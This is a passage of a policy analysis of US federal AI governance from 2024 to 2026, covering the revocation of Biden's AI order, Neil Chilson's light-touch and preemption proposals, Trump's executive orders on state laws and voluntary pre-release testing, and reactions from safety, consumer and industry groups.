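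Alvaro Bedoya, an FTC commissioner who was contesting his dismissal by Trump, told the House Judiciary Committee that private contracts could be keeping startups out. FTC staff had studied three partnerships between large cloud providers and AI developers. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud services. One provider admitted in an internal document that it could not serve "a growing number of startups" that needed short bursts of computing capacity. Chilson's figure for the largest cloud provider does not rule this out, since three strong competitors can still leave little capacity for newcomers. The Biden order's research pilot at least gave computing power to people who did not own any.

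The competition argument therefore fails as an objection to the reporting duties, but it is a reasonable worry about who writes voluntary standards. Chilson gave little evidence, though, that the largest companies were writing these particular standards.

### A restrained response from ARI

ARI wanted more federal oversight of advanced AI, but its executive director, Eric Gastfriend, did not protest the revocation. He said that day that Trump still had "a strong foundation" for AI policy, dating back to an order from Trump's first term. Three days later, Gastfriend called Executive Order 14179 "a placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy, according to MacKenzie in *Trump Issues AI Executive Order*. He added that the new instruction should surprise nobody because agencies had already frozen their work under the Biden order.

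Some of this restraint was probably tactical, since a group hoping to influence the new administration had good reason not to begin by denouncing it. Lovelace reported that in November 2024 ARI had been collecting signatures to make Elon Musk the president's special adviser on AI, arguing that he had both built AI and warned about its risks.

But the restraint also made sense because the AI Safety Institute, which Americans for Responsible Innovation most wanted to keep, was still open. Robusto warned that closing it would create a "vacuum" in the government's ability to test and understand the most advanced models, harming both industry and the public. He expected the institute to be renamed, at least.

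Other safety-focused groups, including the Center for AI Policy, the Future of Life Institute, Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, have their own positions, which cannot be inferred from ARI's calm response to the revocation.

### Consumer, civil-rights and progressive critics

The angriest responses came from organizations with concerns beyond severe risks from advanced AI. In Public Citizen's *Trump Revokes Biden's EO on AI, Increasing Risk to Americans*, Robert Weissman, the consumer group's co-president, called the revocation "a giant handout to Trump's new techbro friends." Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser who had helped shape Biden's approach to AI, condemned it as a politically motivated repeal "with no thoughtful replacement" and as payback to Silicon Valley billionaires. In her statement, the Center for American Progress' *CAP's Alondra Nelson Condemns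 Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order*, she also asked whether it had been too much to expect developers to be open about their safety testing.

Weissman and Chilson thus made the same criticism of opposite policies, that they helped the biggest companies. Weissman has the better case on the immediate effect, because the companies that no longer had to report were by definition those training the largest models. But "giant" is an exaggeration, since they were spared some paperwork and scrutiny. Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the AI company Scale and a supporter of Trump's approach, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the order was too long and that he strongly agreed with some parts, but he declined to name what was harmful in it.

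### Where the positions differ

Chilson and the order's defenders disagreed on four questions, though less on some of them than their language suggests.

| Question | Chilson | Americans for Responsible Innovation | EPIC and the Center for American Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the government need early information about powerful models? | It may gather information, but not by these compulsory reports | Yes, and it needs a body that can test them | Yes, developers should be open about safety |
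| Who bears the burden of proof? | Those who want new rules | No clear position; wants the government able to find out | Those who remove safeguards |
| Should rules apply to models or uses? | Uses | Focuses on advanced models | Both |
| May the executive act before Congress? | Not to bind companies under a general statute | Worked with the order, but also sought legislation | Defended the order without raising the issue |

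The case for early information is that before a release, only the developer knows what its tests found. Companies can volunteer the results, as several had promised Biden they would, but Robusto was unsure whether they would keep doing so under Trump. Companies also have the most reason to withhold results when the results are bad. A counterargument is that a threshold based on computing power misses capable models that need less of it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released an efficient and powerful model on the day of the revocation.

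The Trump administration ended the compulsory reports but later came to see some value in early access to models. Trump's order of 2 June 2026 provides for voluntary testing of the most advanced models by national security agencies, according to Mahmood (2026) in *AFPI Responds to New AI EO*. It also rules out mandatory licensing or approval before release, as *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) noted.

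EPIC wrote that there was "no evidence" that basic transparency and reporting had stifled AI, and Chilson's figures for 2024 contain none. EPIC was less convincing about the benefits. It pointed to extensive evidence that existing AI harms individuals and communities, but the reporting duties mostly concerned other dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Melugin preferred to wait and see what problems arose and whether existing law could handle them. Waiting is sensible when a mistake is small and easy to correct, but it is a poor rule for a model that could help someone make a weapon. Asking a few companies for test results is a modest precaution.

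Chilson wanted AI regulated by use. He asked Congress to give general-purpose AI as much freedom as possible and to clarify obligations in particular fields such as health care and transportation. A day earlier he had told the House Oversight Committee that this "light-touch, sector-specific approach" had made American AI successful, and that existing laws on consumer protection, civil rights and safety held companies accountable. The approach works well for a faulty diagnostic tool, because a hospital and a health regulator stand between the model and the patient. It works much less well for a criminal who uses a general-purpose model to attack a power grid, because authorities can usually act only after the attack. A government can also regulate both particular uses and general-purpose models, and the Biden order did some of each.

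The two sides were closest on the role of Congress. Melugin said she would not have supported the Biden order even if she had agreed with its rules, because they had not gone through Congress or the courts. ARI did not insist on executive action. Robusto said the use of the Defense Production Act had "stirred some controversy" and did not defend it, while his organization helped lead the coalition asking Congress to authorize the AI Safety Institute. The R Street Institute, which welcomed the revocation, also thought Congress, not the president, should authorize such a body.

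Chilson could consistently welcome Trump's revocation even though it came by executive order. He had objected to a president placing duties on private companies, and a president needs no statute to withdraw his predecessor's instructions. But in 2024 he had asked for a correction from Congress or the courts, and the revocation came from neither. It left the Defense Production Act unchanged and the legal dispute unsettled, so a later president could impose the same duties on the first day in office.

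## What the institute wanted instead, and federal policy since, 2025 to 2026

On 14 March 2025, less than eight weeks after Trump revoked the Biden order, Neil Chilson and Josh Smith sent the White House their recommendations. The administration had asked the public for ideas for the AI action plan required by Executive Order 14179. Chilson and Smith strongly supported that order's goal of American AI dominance, but saw two domestic threats to it: state legislatures, which were considering more than 700 AI bills, and the red tape that slowed the building of infrastructure.

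### What "light touch" would mean in practice

Chilson and Smith wanted one national regime that would be "light touch, permissionless, and innovator-led". It would regulate uses of AI rather than models. They regarded a model as general-purpose software that poses no inherent risk to consumers until somebody puts it to a particular use.

Chilson and Smith wanted enforcement agencies to distinguish between a model's developer and the "deployers" who use it in their products, and the Justice Department to argue for this distinction in private lawsuits. If a company built a diagnostic tool on another firm's language model, for example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would regulate the tool as a medical device but would have no authority over the model. If the tool harmed a patient, the company that built it would usually be liable, not the model's developer. They reasoned that a developer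 cannot foresee every use of its model and would restrict the model too much if it were liable for all of them. They also expected small and open-source developers to suffer most from such liability.

This is sensible when a developer publishes its model's weights and loses control of them. It is less helpful for a product like ChatGPT, where OpenAI is both developer and deployer. Deliberate misuse is again the hardest case, because Chilson and Smith wanted liability to fall on the "most proximate cause of harm", which may be a criminal the victim never finds.

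They also proposed a federal regulatory sandbox, in which agencies relax specific rules for a company for a limited time and monitor the results. Organizers would admit companies, match them with the relevant agencies, help negotiate temporary agreements, and recommend changes in the law based on what they learned. Utah already had a sandbox. Its first agreement was with ElizaChat, a mental wellness app for teenagers, as Chilson told the House Oversight Committee that April. A sandbox suits a product like that because regulators can end the trial if it goes badly, but it is much less useful for a powerful model that millions of people can use on the day of its release.

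New federal AI rules would face a cost-benefit test. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews regulations for the White House, would write a scoring guide covering economic effects, risk, America's position relative to other countries, and simplicity. That office and the vice president's office would then review every proposed rule. Cost-benefit review is reasonable for any regulation, but this version would probably lean against precaution, because reviewers would ask whether a rule reduced "empirical and significant risks", and there is little empirical evidence about disasters that have never happened.

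Chilson and Smith also wanted the Commerce Department to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Standards Institute, "depoliticize" it and fold it back into NIST, the standards agency. They thought a standards body loses credibility when it makes controversial policy decisions that belong to elected officials. In the energy half of the comment, the institute called for faster grid connections, shorter environmental reviews and looser rules for nuclear power.

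### The campaign against state laws

Chilson and Smith's most forceful proposals concerned the states. They asked Trump for an executive order telling agencies to issue guidance on when a state's AI rules would make it ineligible for federal money. The two funding sources they named were the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing, and the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment program (BEAD). The order would also speed up federal permits in states with AI-friendly rules and declare federal contractors exempt from state AI rules that hindered their work.

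The attorney general would also prepare to support private lawsuits under the dormant commerce clause, the doctrine that states may not unduly burden interstate commerce even where Congress has passed no law.

They also wanted Congress to preempt restrictive state laws. One statute they suggested would limit developers' liability for harm that third parties cause with a model. Another would exempt developers who followed a set of light-touch practices from other state and federal regulatory requirements. A third, a "right to compute", would allow the government to restrict the lawful use of computing power only for a compelling reason and by narrow means.

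The administration published its Action Plan in July 2025, with more than 90 policy actions under the headings of innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, according to Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan*. The first two headings cover much the same ground as the comment. Trump signed three executive orders alongside the plan, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Releases AI Action Plan and Three Executive Orders*. The data center order fits the comment well. The other two promoted AI exports and directed agencies to buy "ideologically neutral" language models, neither of which Chilson and Smith had proposed.

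The closest match came on 11 December 2025, when Trump signed Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, on grounds including interstate commerce. The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to BEAD's non-deployment funds, as far as federal law allowed. Agencies also had to consider making other grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce such laws. Trump's advisers were to draft a preemption bill that spared state laws on subjects including child safety and the state's own use of AI.

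The order resembles Chilson and Smith's comment, but no available source shows that officials relied on it. Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* noted that the interstate commerce provision closely resembled an argument the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published in September 2025. Chilson and Smith had made a similar proposal six months before that, but they had also cited an earlier paper from the same firm, so the idea may already have been circulating among like-minded people. They had allowed the government to reuse their text without attribution, which makes any borrowing harder to trace.

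Safety-focused groups and others opposed the order. In MacKenzie's *President Signs Preemption Executive Order*, Brad Carson, ARI's president, predicted that it would "hit a brick wall in the courts" and complained that it attacked state safeguards without any federal replacement. Similarly, the privacy group EPIC's *Executive Order Outlines Concepts of Plan for AI Regulation* (2025) found no specific policy in it beyond removing barriers and encouraging adoption. In Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, Drew Garner of the Benton Institute for Broadband & Society said the order held $21 billion "hostage". The law firm Gibson Dunn's *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) advised companies to assume that states would keep passing and enforcing AI laws.

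### "Muscular executive action"

In 2024 Chilson criticized Biden for acting without Congress. A year later he and Smith wrote that the country needed "muscular executive action" and proposed to "Empower the Executive to Direct AI Policy".

These positions are mostly compatible. The president runs the executive branch, so he can tell agencies how to weigh costs, which lawsuits to support and what to call an office in the Commerce Department. These instructions don't force private companies to do anything, whereas Biden's reporting requirements did. Chilson had already drawn this distinction in 2024, when he accepted Biden's instructions about the government's own use of AI, so he did not invent it for Trump's benefit.

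The funding conditions are harder to defend this way. They place no duty on private firms, but they use money that Congress set aside for broadband to press elected legislatures to give up their own laws. Because BEAD funds broadband, Trump had to connect it to AI, so he told Commerce to explain how a patchwork of state AI laws threatened broadband projects and the growth of applications that need fast networks. Chilson had complained that Biden's use of the Defense Production Act had no limiting principle. The same objection applies to Trump's reasoning, since a state's privacy or tax laws could also slow the growth of applications that use broadband.

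Chilson and Smith worded their request more mildly than Trump worded his order. They asked for guidance on eligibility, which could have meant applying only conditions Congress had already written. But such guidance would probably have affected very few states and would hardly have been muscular.

The contractor exemption, which Trump left out of the December order, is the weakest of the proposals. Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework"* (2025) pointed out that only Congress can pass a law that preempts state law. Courts sometimes protect federal contractors from state rules that obstruct federal work, but they base that protection on the Constitution or a statute, not on a president's declaration.

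By December, Congress had also twice declined to preempt state AI laws. That summer the Senate rejected a pause of up to ten years almost unanimously, according to *CHT's Response to President Trump's Executive Order on State AI Preemption*, from the Center for Humane Technology. Congress's refusal did not make the funding conditions unlawful. But Chilson had treated pending bills as a reason for Biden to hold back, and a clear defeat in the Senate seems a better reason for Trump to do the same.

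No statement by Chilson or the institute on the December order itself is readily available. The closest is a letter to Congress of 28 January 2026, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), which Chilson signed with representatives of more than 40 other organizations. They praised Trump's foresight in general terms and asked Congress for temporary preemption while it worked out a national framework. Unlike Chilson's testimony and the comment, the letter was written "on behalf of our respective organizations", so it is good evidence of the institute's own position, which is consistent with what Chilson said in 2024 about who should make the law.

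### Preemption or immunity?

The White House sent Congress its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 20 March 2026. Several of its recommendations matched the comment: preemption, regulatory sandboxes, better access to federal data, and a ban on penalizing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. Chilson called the document a "serious framework" in Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026). Chilson and Smith had not asked for another of its recommendations, that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand frontier (the most advanced) models.

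Critics said that preemption would give AI companies immunity. Chilson (2026), in *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*, replied that the framework would stop states from creating new duties aimed at developers but would leave general tort law in place. A person harmed by a carelessly designed product could still sue for negligence. He is right, and the difference is important. But the statutes he and Smith had suggested a year earlier went further. Their cap on liability for third-party misuse would be a partial immunity.

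Chilson's better argument was that a developer sells the same model in every state, so the strictest state can set the rules for the whole country without a mandate from anyone outside it. This is a good reason for Congress to legislate, but it doesn't justify removing state rules before Congress has agreed on any of its own, which is what ARI objected to.

### The return of pre-release testing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it described as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company restricted access to selected partners. Federal agencies rushed to get access, and Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the FDA's for drugs, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

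Trump planned to sign a milder order on 21 May, under which developers could volunteer their models for government review up to 90 days before release. He called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, after his former AI adviser David Sacks phoned him. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, supported the draft but questioned whether the government could handle the reviews, citing Chilson's observation that developers had recently released six models in three months. Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit on 2 June. CSIS thought the change probably reflected a compromise between officials worried about security and those sympathetic to the technology industry. Nothing suggests that Chilson's point influenced the change.

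The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, differs from Biden's reporting duties in more than being voluntary:

| | Biden's reporting duties | June 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| What the government gets | Information, including test results | Access to the model, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners |
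| Dangers covered | Several, including biological weapons and cyberattacks | Cyber capabilities |
| Which models | A published threshold, 10^26 operations by default | A classified benchmark, applied by the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) |

Trump's framework is in some respects more intrusive than Biden's. Biden asked companies for their test results, while Trump invited intelligence officials to examine the models and help choose who got early access.

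Chilson gave the order qualified approval. He welcomed the clause ruling out mandatory licensing and thought the shorter window gave companies more certainty. But he noted that the government had no firm deadline for deciding whether a model was covered, or for giving its views on trusted partners after the 30 days. Officials could use these gaps to favor some companies over others. He still thought the order might improve on the existing informal arrangements, and he wanted Congress to watch it closely.

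The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduced Chilson's statement in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, worries far more about advanced AI but shared many of Chilson's concerns. He also feared officials would pick winners and wanted Congress to put the system into law. He thought the order was better than nothing but disliked its secrecy, the NSA's central role and the neglect of dangers other than cyberattacks. Unlike Chilson, he gave no weight to the clause against licensing, because he expected no leading developer would dare to refuse.

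Chilson might have been expected to share that suspicion, since he had warned in 2024 that voluntary guidance hardens into a legal standard. If a company skips the federal review and a criminal then uses its model to shut down a hospital, the victims' lawyers will point out that it skipped the review, though the classified benchmark would make such a case harder to argue. Chilson did not raise this risk in his statement. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, does raise the risk of compulsion, calling the order a voluntary framework "with mandatory implications."

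Safety-focused groups mostly wanted the order to go further. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, called it "an important step in the right direction" but said voluntary frameworks were not enough, according to his organization's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said companies "cannot be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily", according to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*.

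CSIS doubted that the order would change much in practice. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release. The center, formerly the AI Safety Institute, now has a name close to the one Chilson and Smith proposed and is part of NIST, as they wanted, but it still tests models for national security risks.

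### Was there an emergency after all?

Mythos does not show that Chilson was wrong to say in March 2024 that there was no AI emergency, because no model of that time could do what Anthropic described two years later. Trump did not declare an emergency or invoke the Defense Production Act in June 2026.

Chilson's conclusion has held up less well. He offered the argument that AI was continuing a decades-long trend as reassurance, but a technology that improves steadily can still become dangerous. Biden's reporting requirements covered tests of AI's ability to find and exploit software flaws, the same ability that alarmed the Trump administration in 2026. Such reports are meant to give the government early warning. A government that waits for an emergency before requesting them will learn of the danger no sooner than everyone else, and the scramble for access to Mythos looks much like that.

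Chilson can fairly reply that Anthropic disclosed what Mythos could do and restricted access without any legal duty to do so, and that the leading American developers had agreed to testing. The government may therefore be able to get what it needs without compulsion, but this depends on every leading developer continuing to cooperate, including one that has found something embarrassing. The return of testing supports Biden's view that the government needs early information about powerful models, but it doesn't settle whether the government has to compel companies to provide it.

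### Positions in late 2026

Both sides now want a federal law but disagree about what should be in it. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed preempting state AI laws for three years, the kind of time limit requested in the January letter. A safety group objected that their draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In August, a policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI argued in Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) that Congress should not let the fight over preemption stop it from passing a law the country needed anyway.

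Senate negotiators went further in September. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would preempt state laws, but also place a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The institute has no readily available statement on the draft. Chilson would presumably like the preemption and oppose the blocking power, since he praised Trump in June for rejecting mandatory licensing. He could not object that Congress had been left out, as he did with Biden's order. By late September, though, Congress looked unlikely to pass any major AI law before the November elections, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).
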